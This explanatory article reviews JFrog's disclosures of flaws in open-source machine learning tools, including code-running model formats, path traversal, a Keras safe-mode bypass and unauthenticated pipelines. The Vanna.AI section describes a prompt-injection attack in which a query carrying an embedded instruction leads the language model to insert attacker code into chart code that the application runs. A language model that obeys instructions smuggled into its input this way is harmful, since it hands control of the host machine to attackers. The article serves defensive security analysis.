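# JFrog's disclosures of vulnerabilities in open-source machine learning tools

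## What JFrog examined and how it classified the flaws

Organisations that use machine learning often manage their models with an MLOps platform, software that automates their training, storage and deployment. Many of these platforms are open source. In 2024 the security research team at JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing, checking and distributing software, searched for flaws in them and in related open-source tools, including MLflow, Weave, H2O and Mage AI. The team published its findings in advisories, a conference talk and several blog posts. Some flaws let an attacker read private files, and others let an attacker run programs on the machines that hold an organisation's models and data.

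JFrog has a commercial interest in the subject. Its annual report for 2025 lists among JFrog's products a store for models (Artifactory), a scanner that detects malicious models (part of Advanced Security) and an MLOps platform (JFrog ML). In late June 2024, between the research team's first advisories and its conference talk, JFrog agreed to buy Qwak AI, the maker of an MLOps platform, for $230 million, according to ITPro's *JFrog to acquire AI platform Qwak for $230 million*. The annual report also credits the security research team with information that customers receive through the Xray scanner. The commercial interest matters more for JFrog's general statements about how dangerous open-source machine learning tools are than for its reports of particular bugs, which anyone can check against public source code.

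### What an attacker would want from each component

Suppose a delivery company wants a model that predicts how long each trip will take. A data scientist chooses an algorithm and trains it on records of past trips, producing a model that other programs can query. The data scientist's laptop is an ML client, a machine that loads models or data from elsewhere; an automated build job is another. The laptop is valuable to an attacker mainly because it often holds saved passwords or keys for the company's shared servers. An attacker could also steal the trip records, or alter them so that the next model learns the wrong thing.

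New trips come in every day, so the company automates retraining with an ML pipeline, a scripted sequence of steps, usually in Python, that prepares data and trains, tests and deploys a model. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), the main account of JFrog's research, compares this to the nightly builds of ordinary software development, with a change in the data triggering a training run just as a change in the source code triggers a build. If the new model passes its evaluation, the pipeline puts it into production. A pipeline may therefore have access to the data, the training and the publication of models all at once. Pipelines also run code by design, so anyone with permission to create one can run their own program on the server. This is harmless only as long as the server verifies who is making the request.

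The finished model goes into a model registry, a server that stores an organisation's trained models and their versions. MLflow is a popular example. Data scientists upload versions, compare them and mark some for production, and other machines routinely download the latest one. An attacker could copy confidential models from the registry, but one who can change a stored model could gain more by putting code into it, because the organisation's own machines will download the altered copy and open it.

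A company can put a model into production by building it into an application or by model serving, which means running the model on a server so that other programs can query it. Seldon Core, one of the platforms JFrog studied, packages a model in a container (a partly isolated environment for running software) and gives it a standard interface. A serving platform often has several models loaded and answers live queries, so an attacker who controls it can steal models or change the answers that users get. JFrog noted that permission to add a new model is easier to get than permission to edit an existing one.

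### Identifiers, scores and disclosure

A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, so that researchers, suppliers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE Program, but organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. A supplier's scope often consists of the products it owns, develops or maintains, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, and research teams can also become authorities. JFrog (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had become an authority, joining about 180 others. It said one benefit was that an authority can control the details of a flaw until it publishes them with the identifier already attached.

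JFrog used this power to assign identifiers to its own MLflow findings. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2024) lists JFrog as the assigner of both CVE-2024-27132 and CVE-2024-27133. No outsider had to agree before JFrog issued them, so the identifiers alone are weak evidence that the flaws are real. Both records also link to a proposed code change in MLflow's own repository, which is better evidence.

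The second of these flaws received two different CVSS scores, which rate a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions: whether the attack can come over a network, how hard it is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something first, and how badly the attack damages the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. JFrog scored the flaw 7.5, or "high". The National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, scored it 9.6, or "critical".

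JFrog gave this flaw a lower score than NIST did, even though JFrog has products to sell. They disagreed on only two points. JFrog rated the attack as complex, while NIST did not and also held that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The formula adds a figure for exploitability to one for impact, which gives 1.6 + 5.9 = 7.5 for JFrog. NIST's ratings give 2.8 + 6.0 = 8.8, which version 3.1 of CVSS multiplies by 1.08 because the damage can spread. Rounded up to one decimal, the result is 9.6.

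Neither number predicts whether attackers will exploit the flaw. GCVE also lists an estimate from EPSS, a statistical model of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 11 November 2026, the estimate for the same MLflow flaw was about 0.65 per cent. JFrog warns in its product documentation that CVSS scores alone do not give a clear picture of real-world risk, though the warning introduces the company's own ratings, which it markets as an improvement.

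Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw to the supplier privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. They often set a deadline so that a supplier cannot prevent publication by never replying. Governments encourage the practice. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies issued together, advises suppliers to publish a policy on how to report flaws and to set up a process for assessing and fixing them. The date on an advisory is therefore the date of publication, which is later than the date of discovery. JFrog reserved the identifier for the second MLflow flaw on 20 February 2024, three days before it published, and had presumably known of the flaw for longer.

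### Inherent and implementation vulnerabilities

JFrog built its classification around the fact that much dangerous behaviour never gets a CVE. It uses "inherent vulnerability" for a danger built into a format or process, which normally gets no CVE and no patch. An "implementation vulnerability" is an ordinary programming or design error in one product, which the maintainers can patch.

The standard example of an inherent danger is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file and loading them back. The security firm Trail of Bits calls it "notoriously insecure" in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can tell Python to call a function. This lets pickle restore almost any object, including a trained model, but it also lets an attacker write a file that starts a program.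 Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, before the user has done anything with the contents. The attacker can therefore run any program they choose on the victim's machine, which is called arbitrary code execution.

JFrog described a hypothetical Python library with a function that extracts pickled data from a piece of text and unpickles it. The function's name makes clear that it unpickles data, and a malicious input would cause it to run an attacker's code. According to JFrog, the general view is that the library should not get a CVE, because the responsibility lies with whoever calls the function. Python's own documentation warns against unpickling data from an untrusted source, the function's name serves as a second warning, and the library's documentation hopefully includes one too. In most cases, the function also couldn't be fixed without breaking it, because unpickling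 is its whole purpose.

An older test from the CVE Program gives the same answer. Under one version of this test, in the program's *CVE Counting Rules*, a flaw got an identifier only if the report gave evidence of a mistake or design oversight that violates the system's security policy. A function that works exactly as documented violates no policy, however risky it is to use.

The same reasoning covers most machine learning models, because many popular model formats, not only those based on pickle, have code execution on load, which means that opening the file runs code stored inside it. In *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), JFrog's team wrote that a library needs no CVE for running the code in a malicious model in such a format, since there is nothing to fix. JFrog worried that machine learning users may not know which everyday actions are unsafe with a stranger's file. Python developers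 have had years to learn about pickle, but machine learning is a younger field. Its users will get no patch or CVE for these dangers; as JFrog put it, "either you know about them or you don't". The team also counted two other dangers as inherent: a dataset library that ran scripts downloaded with the data, and the way Jupyter, a popular notebook program for data scientists, displays web content.

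The distinction between inherent and implementation vulnerabilities is useful but less firm than the definitions suggest. JFrog classified missing authentication, where a server lets anyone on the network submit code, as an implementation vulnerability. It wrote that implementation vulnerabilities should get a CVE and a patch, but conceded that most cases of missing authentication get no CVE. A flaw in H2O, a machine learning platform written in Java, is hard to classify for a different reason. H2O rebuilds Java objects from an imported model file, so a malicious model can run code, much as a malicious pickle file can. That flaw received a CVE. JFrog criticized H2O in its advisory for accepting any type of object without a list of permitted ones, which implies that a repair was possible. But pickle loading can be restricted in a similar way, and the PyTorch library has an option meant to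 admit only harmless types of data. Whether a danger counts as inherent therefore depends partly on what users have been told to expect, and maintainers can sometimes remove an inherent danger by changing a default.

Path traversal, by contrast, is an implementation error, and it appears in several of the tools. It lets an attacker read or write files outside the permitted directory. For example, a server might offer downloads from the folder `/data/models`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so `/data/models/../keys.txt` starts in the permitted folder but leads to `/data/keys.txt`. A program that checks only how the path begins will send the file. The fix is to work out the final location first and check that. A flaw that allows reading exposes passwords and keys. One that allows writing may let an attacker replace a file that the machine will later run or load, which can lead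 to arbitrary code execution.

### From the first advisories to the count of 22

JFrog's disclosures began on 23 February 2024 with two advisories on MLflow. *MLflow untrusted recipe XSS* (2024) concerned a malicious "recipe", MLflow's name for a ready-made pipeline configuration, and *MLflow untrusted dataset XSS* (2024) concerned a malicious dataset. JFrog researcher Uriya Yavnieli found both flaws, which affected versions up to 2.9.2.

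JFrog published more advisories that summer. On 21 July it published one on H2O and one on Guardrails AI, a tool for checking the output of language models. An advisory on Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for tracking applications built on language models, followed on 31 July. Five on Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, came out on 22 and 23 August.

In the same month the team presented its work at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, and on 20 August it published the written version, the broadest piece of the series. The team had examined six of the most popular open-source MLOps platforms to see what an attacker could do to each inside a company's network. *From MLOps to MLOops* reported that the research had led to "more than 20" CVEs.

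JFrog described individual bugs in two further posts, both titled *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024). The first, dated 4 November, covered flaws in servers and gave a new total of 22 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. The second, dated 4 December, covered flaws in ML clients and in the handling of "safe" model formats, such as Safetensors, which are not designed to run code when loaded.

JFrog's August and November figures can't be added to give a total of more than 40 flaws, because they probably overlap by at least one. The recipe flaw in MLflow appears in both the August post and the December post, whose four flaws are among the 22 counted in November, according to SC Media's *ML clients, ‘safe’ model formats exploitable through open-source AI vulnerabilities*. The two figures may share most of their flaws, but JFrog has not published a list that would settle it. They also count different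 things, since the August figure is for CVEs and the November figure is for vulnerabilities, some of which have no CVE. A flaw in ZenML Cloud received none because it was in a hosted service, and JFrog gave no identifier for one in PyTorch. Not all 22 date from the "past few months" that JFrog mentioned in November, since the identifier for a flaw in MLeap, a library for deploying models, is from 2023.

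The two *Bug Bonanza* posts describe only 12 of the 22 flaws in detail, covering nine of the 15 projects. The November post describes eight: four in Mage AI and one each in Weave, ZenML Cloud, the database Deep Lake, and Vanna.AI, a library that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The December post describes one each in MLflow, H2O, PyTorch and MLeap. The posts do not identify the other ten flaws, but JFrog may have covered some of them in separate advisories, such as the one on Guardrails AI.

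## Flaws that reach the data scientist's machine

An attacker can reach a data scientist's laptop by publishing a file the data scientist will want to open. The attack may exploit an inherent vulnerability in the file's format or an implementation vulnerability in the program that opens it. JFrog reported examples of both.

### Files that run code by design

Pickle files are the best-known model files that can run code when loaded, but JFrog showed that other formats can too. One is H5, which the popular neural network library Keras can use to save models. A Keras model is made of layers that each perform one step of a calculation. The file stores only settings and numbers for a standard layer, but developers can also write a step in Python, called a Lambda layer, and Keras saves its compiled code in the file. JFrog put code that opened a calculator program into an H5 model, and the calculator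 started as soon as Keras loaded the file.

*Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*, a guide from the security company Snyk, gives a longer list of formats that can carry such an attack, including Keras H5, ONNX and TorchScript (a PyTorch format). It does not list Safetensors, because a Safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers.

In 2024, loading a dataset from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, could run code. People may be less wary of a dataset than of a model, since a dataset ought to contain only records. Hugging Face's Datasets library can download and open a dataset with two lines of Python. Some datasets need custom code to load correctly, so the library looked for a Python script with the same name as the dataset's repository and ran it by default. JFrog's example was a harmless set of test questions with such a script in its repository. JFrog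 found no other dataset library that did the same.

JFrog argued that an engineer could easily be unaware of the script. However, the library had displayed a warning about custom code since the version described in Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, and Hugging Face had removed the permissive default by the time JFrog's post appeared.

### How a recipe could take over JupyterLab

CVE-2024-27132 in MLflow started from a recipe's main file, which was never supposed to run anything. The file is written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. In MLflow's example for predicting New York taxi fares, the settings specify the fare as the column to predict and set the maximum error allowed for a model to enter the registry.

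To show the flaw, JFrog took a sample recipe that sorts wines into red and white and replaced the name of the column to predict with a short script in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The data had no column of that name, so the run failed. MLflow produced an error message that quoted the bad name, then pasted the message unchanged into a web page it built to report the failure.

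HTML, the language that describes web pages, marks its instructions with angle brackets. Before a program adds outside text to a page, it should escape the text, which means replacing those brackets with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. MLflow did not escape the message, so the browser treated the column name as HTML and ran the script in it. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in the user's browser.

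A script in a browser normally can't do much to the computer itself. However, data scientists often use MLflow inside JupyterLab, the current version of the Jupyter notebook program. JupyterLab is a web application in which the user types Python, runs it and sees the output underneath. The output can include HTML, which is useful for charts and tables. JFrog pointed out that JupyterLab does not isolate this output from the rest of the application, so a script in the output can operate the page as if it were the user, including by running Python.

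JFrog's demonstration script added a new cell, filled it with Python code and pressed the run button. JupyterLab ran the code as if the user had typed it, so the script did not have to break out of the browser. The code runs on the machine that hosts the Jupyter server, which may be the data scientist's laptop or a server shared across the organisation.

JFrog described two ways to deliver a malicious recipe. An attacker could publish it where the victim would fetch it, or alter a trustworthy recipe as it crossed an insecure network. In many such cases, though, the attacker would not need the flaw, because a recipe is a directory that contains Python files for the individual steps as well as the YAML file. An attacker who controls the whole directory can put malicious code in the Python files. The flaw matters more if the attacker controls only the YAML file, or if the victim checks the Python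 code but not the settings.

CVE-2024-27133 does not have this limitation. The script comes from the fields of a dataset's table, which MLflow also failed to clean before displaying them, according to JFrog. Malicious data is therefore enough for the attack to succeed, even if the data scientist wrote the recipe and its code is trustworthy. In some organisations, an attacker might not have to supply a dataset. If the delivery company's trip records include notes typed by customers, a customer could put a script there, though it would run only if MLflow displayed that field. JFrog did not demonstrate such a case.

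JFrog concluded from its work on MLflow and Jupyter that people should treat every XSS flaw in a machine learning library as potential arbitrary code execution, because data scientists may use the library in Jupyter. The conclusion depends on the library being used there. If MLflow runs in an automated job, there may be no browser to run the injected script, and on a web page outside Jupyter the script can't start Python this way. JFrog thought it likely that data scientists run MLflow inside JupyterLab, but gave no figures. Given Jupyter's popularity, the assumption seems reasonable for a data scientist's laptop, but it is weaker for an automated build job.

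### Importing a model into H2O

The H2O flaw, CVE-2024-6960, does not depend on a browser or Jupyter. H2O can spread its work over a cluster of machines, and it sends Java objects between them in a format called Iced. It uses the same format to export and import models. An imported model includes its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. JFrog found that H2O rebuilt these settings with a standard Java tool that recreates any type of object it finds in the file.

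This kind of attack takes more work than one with pickle, because the saved data can't directly make Java call a function. The attacker has to use classes (types of object) already installed on the victim's machine. Some classes run their own code when Java rebuilds their objects. By nesting objects of several such classes, an attacker can set off a series of calls that ends in starting a program. Security researchers call such a combination a gadget, and a public tool generates gadgets for common Java libraries.

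A list of permitted classes, which H2O lacked, would have stopped this, because rebuilding a few settings requires only a few harmless types. GitLab's *H2O vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5. The attacker needs no account, but the attack is complex and requires a user to import the malicious model through H2O's web page or programming interface.

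JFrog grouped the H2O flaw with attacks on ML clients, but the attacker's code runs wherever H2O runs. A data scientist who imports a model into a shared H2O cluster therefore exposes the cluster, and perhaps not their own laptop.

### The evidence against "safe" formats

JFrog argued that an untrusted model can be dangerous to load even in a "safe" format, meaning one that isn't supposed to run code. It cited flaws in PyTorch and MLeap as evidence, and wrote that many users believe they can always load an untrusted model if it is in a format such as Safetensors.

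PyTorch's usual loading function, `torch.load`, reads pickle data. To make this less dangerous, PyTorch offers a `weights_only` option. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained on the project's developer forum that the option replaces the normal pickle reader with one that imports nothing and calls only functions and classes on a fixed list. These are enough to rebuild the weights, the arrays of numbers that a model learns in training.

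TorchScript stores a model as a small program that can run without Python, and JFrog found that this program could include a command to save a file. `torch.load` accepted such a model even with `weights_only` turned on. The program could then overwrite a file on the machine at a location the model's author had chosen in advance.

The program ran only when the victim called the model by passing it some input, not when they loaded it. This is a small obstacle, because people load models to use them, but someone who loaded the file only to inspect it would have been safe. The command could also save only pickle data, which limited what the attacker could write. The attacker could still destroy an important file by overwriting it, but to run code, they would have to replace an existing pickle file that another program would load without protection.

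MLeap's flaw, CVE-2023-5245, was in how it unpacked archives. MLeap can run models from TensorFlow, another machine learning library, which it accepts as zip files. Each file in a zip archive has a path that shows where to put it. MLeap followed these paths without checking that they stayed inside the target directory, so a malicious archive could place files elsewhere on the machine. Security researchers call this form of path traversal Zip Slip. The flaw gave an attacker more freedom than the TorchScript one, because a zip archive can contain any type of file. But again the victim had to run the model on some input, not just load it, because that was when MLeap unpacked the archive. SC Media noted that the attack worked whether or not the model inside was in a "safe" format.

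Neither case involved a flaw in Safetensors. MLeap mishandled a zip archive, and would have done so whatever the archive contained. The PyTorch case showed a weakness in a "safe" way of loading files, not in a "safe" format, because TorchScript stores programs and Snyk lists it among the formats that can carry an attack. JFrog nonetheless advised organisations never to load untrusted models, even in Safetensors. That may be a sensible precaution, but its two examples support a narrower claim, that software can mishandle a file even if the format contains no code. JFrog also summed up its cases by writing that loading an untrusted model can lead to arbitrary code execution, but in the PyTorch and MLeap cases the victim also had to use the model.

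### The bypass of Keras safe mode

In 2025, JFrog published better evidence for its warning. By then, Keras had added a "safe mode", on by default, which stops Keras from loading a Lambda layer with embedded Python code. This blocks the simplest way to hide code in a Keras model. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) described a way around it, which Peng Zhou had discovered independently.

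A model in the newer Keras format includes a text file that describes each layer. JFrog found that a Lambda layer in this file could name a function already on the victim's machine, and give values to pass to it, instead of containing code. Safe mode checked only for embedded code, so it let the layer through. Keras then called the function while rebuilding the model, before the user had done anything with the model.

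Keras always passed an array of numbers to the function as its first input, so the attacker needed a function that would accept the array and still do something useful. Before version 3.9, Keras would look for the function in any Python module it could import. JFrog found a suitable function in Python's standard library that called a second function of the attacker's choice, which could run any system command.

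Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, accepted only functions from Keras's own packages. Eight days later, JFrog showed that a malicious model could still misuse one of these functions, which downloads a file from a given address into a given directory. For example, the model could download a file of login keys into the folder that controls remote access to the victim's account, allowing the attacker to log in.

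The remaining flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-8747 in August, five months after JFrog described it publicly. JFrog's *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 8.8 and lists all versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.11.0 as affected. According to GitLab's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025), the attack works with Keras's default settings, and the victim only has to load the model.

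The Keras case supports JFrog's warning better than the PyTorch and MLeap cases do, because Keras users had a protection against malicious models switched on, and loading a malicious file was still enough to attack them. The case does not show that Safetensors has the same problem. A Keras file has to describe a calculation, so the loader must look up functions by name, and somebody has to decide which names to allow. Safetensors avoids that decision because its files contain only numbers, and another program must already have the code for the model's calculation.

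The case also shows that a list of permitted items has to be narrow to be useful. Keras 3.9 approved whole packages, and so allowed a download function that no model should need while loading. PyTorch's `weights_only` option approves individual functions and classes, which gives an attacker far fewer of them to exploit.

### How PyTorch's defaults and advice have changed

When JFrog published its first advisories, `weights_only` was off by default. PyTorch's early-2024 documentation for `torch.load` warned that malicious pickle data could run code, but made an exception for files loaded with the option on. PyTorch's developers began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the option on by default in version 2.6. mikaylagawarecki said the change was made because pickle is insecure, and cited an incident in which a ByteDance intern put exploits into saved models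 to attack model training on a large cluster.

Version 2.6 also closed the route that JFrog had found. According to its source code, trying to load a TorchScript file with `weights_only` on causes an error. Users can still turn the option off, and PyTorch's error messages mention this as a way to open a refused file, with a warning to do so only if they trust where the file came from.

Other researchers found a more serious problem with the option. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious model run code despite `weights_only`. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, examined the risks of TorchScript for users who relied on the same option.

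PyTorch's developers became more careful about what they promised. The *Security Policy* for version 2.6 called loading with `weights_only` "secure to our knowledge", but noted that it had a much larger attack surface than Safetensors. In October 2025, the developers documented in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* that the option does not prevent denial of service, in which a malicious file makes a program crash or hang, and may not prevent a file from corrupting the program's memory.

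The second limit soon became a practical problem. According to the National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, a malicious file could corrupt memory through the restricted pickle reader itself and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed that flaw. In the same release, PyTorch's developers deprecated TorchScript, meaning they now discourage its use and recommend a replacement.

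PyTorch's current documentation for `torch.load` tells users, "Never load data from an untrusted source". It no longer makes an exception for `weights_only`, even though that option is now the default. PyTorch's developers now give nearly the same advice about `torch.load` as JFrog. They have been more favourable to Safetensors, which their policy for version 2.6 described as the format that "gives the most safety". The policy also recommended running any untrusted model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a malicious program can reach.

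## Flaws in shared servers and how an attack spreads

The attacks on a data scientist's machine all depended on the victim opening a file. But a shared server accepts requests from many people, so someone with an ordinary account, or sometimes no account, can attack it directly. The server is also a more valuable target, because it may hold every model an organisation has trained as well as credentials for other systems.

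### Weave and ZenML Cloud

Weave can run as part of the Weights & Biases server, which also stores an organisation's models. CVE-2024-7340 let anyone with an account on that server read any file on it. Weave has a function that sends users files from one directory. The function checked that this directory appeared in the path above the requested file, but it did not resolve double dots, which move up a directory. A path could therefore start in that directory, climb out of it and still pass the check.

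Weave then gave the path to a tool from the web framework Flask that only sends files from inside a directory the programmer chooses. Weave's developers had chosen the root directory, which contains every file on the machine, so the tool didn't block the attack.

*W&B Weave server remote arbitrary file leak* (2024) describes how JFrog used a flaw in the Weave server to download a database file that contained API keys in plain text. An API key works like a password for programs, so a user who found an administrator's key could act as an administrator. The attack works only if an administrator has an active key. JFrog wrote that this was possible in "various common scenarios" and scored the flaw 8.8.

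ZenML Cloud is the hosted version of ZenML, an MLOps platform for building pipelines and tracking models. Each customer has an organisation, a group of users with one or more ZenML servers. Roles determine what each user can see or change, and an owner can invite an outsider who may only view a particular server.

In JFrog's scenario, the attacker had this viewer access and also owned a separate organisation. The attacker created an administrator role in their own organisation, which they were entitled to do, but assigned the role to the victim's server. ZenML Cloud handled organisation and server permissions separately, and did not check whether the server belonged to the same organisation as the role. The attacker could then take on the role and become an administrator of the victim's server. This gave them access to stored models and secrets, which might include credentials for the storage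 where the victim kept its model files.

Both attacks require a legitimate account, so the likely attacker is an insider, an invited outsider, or someone who has stolen an ordinary user's login.

### Deep Lake and Vanna.AI

The Deep Lake database can import datasets from Kaggle, a public dataset-sharing site, if a developer gives it the dataset's name. The vulnerability CVE-2024-6507 arose because Deep Lake inserted this name into a command and passed it to the system shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell accepts several commands on one line, so it would also run any second command contained in the name.

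The attack used the dataset's name rather than its data, so an attacker had to be able to choose the name. JFrog's *Deep Lake Kaggle dataset command injection* (2024) describes a remote attack on a public application that lets its users pick Kaggle datasets to import. JFrog scored the flaw 8.1, which fits such an application better than a notebook where a data scientist types the names. The attacker could run any command on the server, and so steal or alter the training data in Deep Lake.

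Exploiting Vanna.AI's flaw, CVE-2024-5565, starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. Developers usually put their instructions before the user's text, but the model receives both as a single text and can't reliably distinguish them. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) separates "isolated" prompt injection, where the model can only produce text, from "integrated" prompt injection, where the application acts on what the model writes. Vanna.AI was vulnerable to the integrated kind, which is much more dangerous.

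Suppose a manager at the delivery company asks Vanna.AI which depot had the most late trips. The library sends the question to a language model, which writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Vanna.AI runs the query. By default, it then asks the model for Python code to chart the results, and runs that code. The request for chart code includes the manager's question and the SQL query.

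JFrog first tried telling the model to ignore its instructions. The model complied, but its reply was not valid SQL, so the database rejected it. The researchers then asked for a valid query that only returned a fixed piece of text, which was itself an instruction to the model. The database accepted the query, and Vanna.AI copied it into the request for chart code. The model followed the instruction and put JFrog's code at the top of the chart code, which Vanna.AI then ran. JFrog's code only listed the files in a directory, but the attack would have worked with any Python code.

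Anyone who can ask Vanna.AI questions can attack it this way. Developers can connect the library to a website or a Slack bot, so this might include every employee, or the public. These people can already get data out of the database by asking for it, but the flaw also lets them control the machine that runs Vanna.AI and use it to reach other systems.

Another researcher, Tong Liu, found the flaw independently, and it received a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826. GitLab's *vanna vulnerable to remote code execution caused by prompt injection* (2024) gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox around the code the language model writes. This diagnosis is more useful than prompt injection alone, because a sandbox limits the damage even if an attacker tricks the model. Vanna.AI's guidance, which SC Media quoted, also recommends that developers use a sandbox if they let end users reach the chart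 function.

### Mage AI

Mage AI's web interface includes a terminal where authorised users can run commands on the server. CVE-2024-45187 let some users open this terminal after their accounts had been deleted.

Before running a command, the server required an API key, but every installation used the same one, and anyone could find it in the traffic from Mage AI's web pages without logging in. The server also checked the user's login token and marked the command as allowed if the token was valid, before looking up the token's owner and checking whether that person's role allowed use of the terminal.

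When an administrator deleted a user, the user's token stayed valid until it expired, by default 30 days after its creation. If the deleted user sent a terminal command with that token, the server found no owner for it, skipped the role check and left the command marked as allowed. Someone who had no right to use the terminal, such as a contractor whose account the company had just closed, could therefore gain access to it. The terminal ran with root permissions, which give complete control of the server.

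JFrog's *Mage AI deleted users RCE* (2024) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.1, while GCVE (2024) lists a score of 8.8 from the National Vulnerability Database. JFrog's score for the MLflow flaw was also the lower one. NIST rated the attack as easy, which seems to understate its difficulty, because the attacker needs a deleted account whose token is still valid.

Three other flaws in Mage AI, CVE-2024-45188 to CVE-2024-45190, let users with the "Viewer" role read text files anywhere on the server. All three were cases of path traversal:

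- **File content (CVE-2024-45188):** Mage AI had a function to check that a file was inside the project folder, but the function skipped the check if the server was set up to host several projects. Only servers set up this way were exposed.
- **Git content (CVE-2024-45189):** Mage AI did not check the path when a user asked for a file from a code repository.
- **Pipeline interaction (CVE-2024-45190):** Mage AI used an identifier supplied by the user as part of a file name, again without a check.

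JFrog wrote that all four Mage AI flaws could lead to arbitrary code execution. This is clearly true of the terminal flaw, but the other three only let an attacker read files, and what the attacker could do next would depend on their contents. JFrog gave the example of stealing and cracking the password of someone who could log in to the server remotely. Mage AI opened the files as text, so an attacker could not have read a binary file such as the database of keys in the Weave attack. The Hacker News lists a score of 6.5 for each of these three flaws.

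### Platforms without authentication

JFrog reported in August 2024 that the open-source MLOps platforms Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone with network access run code through their pipeline features. The platforms had no access check by default, so an attacker could use these features as designed, without having to find a faulty check.

The developers of such platforms expect each organisation to run the software on a completely trusted network or to add its own authentication, such as a server that makes users log in before it passes their requests to the platform. JFrog thought few organisations would do either, because many install a platform on their local network and assume it has built-in access control. JFrog did not survey installations to check this. Even a well-protected internal network may not be enough, since an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop is already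 inside it. The maintainers of Ray, another platform with this design, dispute that it is a vulnerability.

Authentication also does not help if an attacker can change the code that a pipeline runs. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team carried out to test clients' defences. In one scenario, the attacker finds a source code access token on a shared drive and uses it to edit a file in one of the company's machine learning projects. The training system fetches the new version and runs it, which gives the attacker control of a training machine in Amazon's SageMaker service. Hawkins notes that such machines often hold credentials for model registries and large stores of company data.

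### How KServe and Seldon Core isolated models

A model-serving platform must load the models its users upload, and many model formats run code when loaded, so anyone who can upload a model can often run code on the server. Platforms usually load models inside containers to limit the damage. JFrog compared two platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, and found it easy to run code inside the container on both by uploading a malicious model.

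The platforms differed in what the attacker could reach from there. KServe kept each model in a separate environment, and JFrog's researchers could not get from their malicious model to other models or to any datasets. Seldon Core put all the models in the same container. If the delivery company ran its trip-time model there next to a fraud detection model, someone who uploaded a third model could copy both or change their answers. In JFrog's own example, an attacker tampers with a model that answers questions about software so that it recommends the attacker's remote-control program to a user who asks for a good image-processing package.

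KServe's isolation had limits too, because containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who can take over the kernel can break out of a container, which is called a container escape. JFrog noted that many Linux flaws that allow this are already public, and cited one from 2022. KServe users are therefore safe from this only if they keep the underlying machines up to date.

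JFrog described an attack on serving platforms in which someone uploads a malicious model, takes over its container, then escapes the container and gains control of the whole server. It listed Seldon Core's design as one way to escape, but this overstates what it had shown. The attack on Seldon Core reached the other models without leaving the container, so an attacker would still have needed to escape to control the rest of the machine.

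### From one laptop to every machine that loads a model

Lateral movement is an attacker's spread from one compromised machine to others in the same organisation. JFrog combined its findings into an attack chain that uses this kind of spread, starting with a public model and ending with the attacker on many of the organisation's machines. It presented the chain at Black Hat and announced a demonstration of an "ML Worm" in its slides. The slide for the demonstration lists a model registry, a remote escalation of privileges and a data scientist, so the researchers may not have shown every step live. JFrog did not report seeing the whole chain in a real attack.

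At the delivery company, the chain could go as follows.

**The attacker publishes a malicious model.** Anyone can upload a model to a site such as Hugging Face. The model has to get past any scanning by the site or the company, and look useful enough for the company's data scientist to choose it. JFrog had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists, so this step is realistic.

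A data scientist can load a model from Hugging Face with about three lines of Python. A malicious model can attack their laptop if its format or the loading software lets it run code and they load it outside a sandbox. The attacker can then do anything on the laptop that the data scientist can.

**The attacker gets into the registry.** This requires missing authentication, a flaw in the registry's software, or credentials saved on the laptop. JFrog considered saved credentials plausible because data scientists use the registry in their normal work. Its slides show an MLflow username and password stored in the laptop's settings. If the saved login belonged to an ordinary user of a Weights & Biases server, the attacker could have used the Weave flaw to try to become an administrator.

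IBM's tests support this step. In a scenario that Hawkins describes, the attacker reached a data scientist's workstation and took the credentials for Microsoft's Azure ML. A notebook there contained an MLflow password in plain text, which the attacker used to log in to the registry and copy models. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes a similar route through an engineer's saved access tokens for Google Cloud. In both cases, though, the attacker got in by phishing and gained wider privileges on the company's network before reaching the workstation. The cases show that an attacker who reaches such a workstation can steal credentials, but not that a malicious model is a common way to reach them.

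**The attacker alters the stored models.** Adding malicious code to a model requires permission to change it, while stealing it requires only permission to read it. The models must also be in a format that can run code when loaded, or the attacker must be able to replace them with models that are. A company that checks each model against a trusted signature before loading it should detect the alteration.

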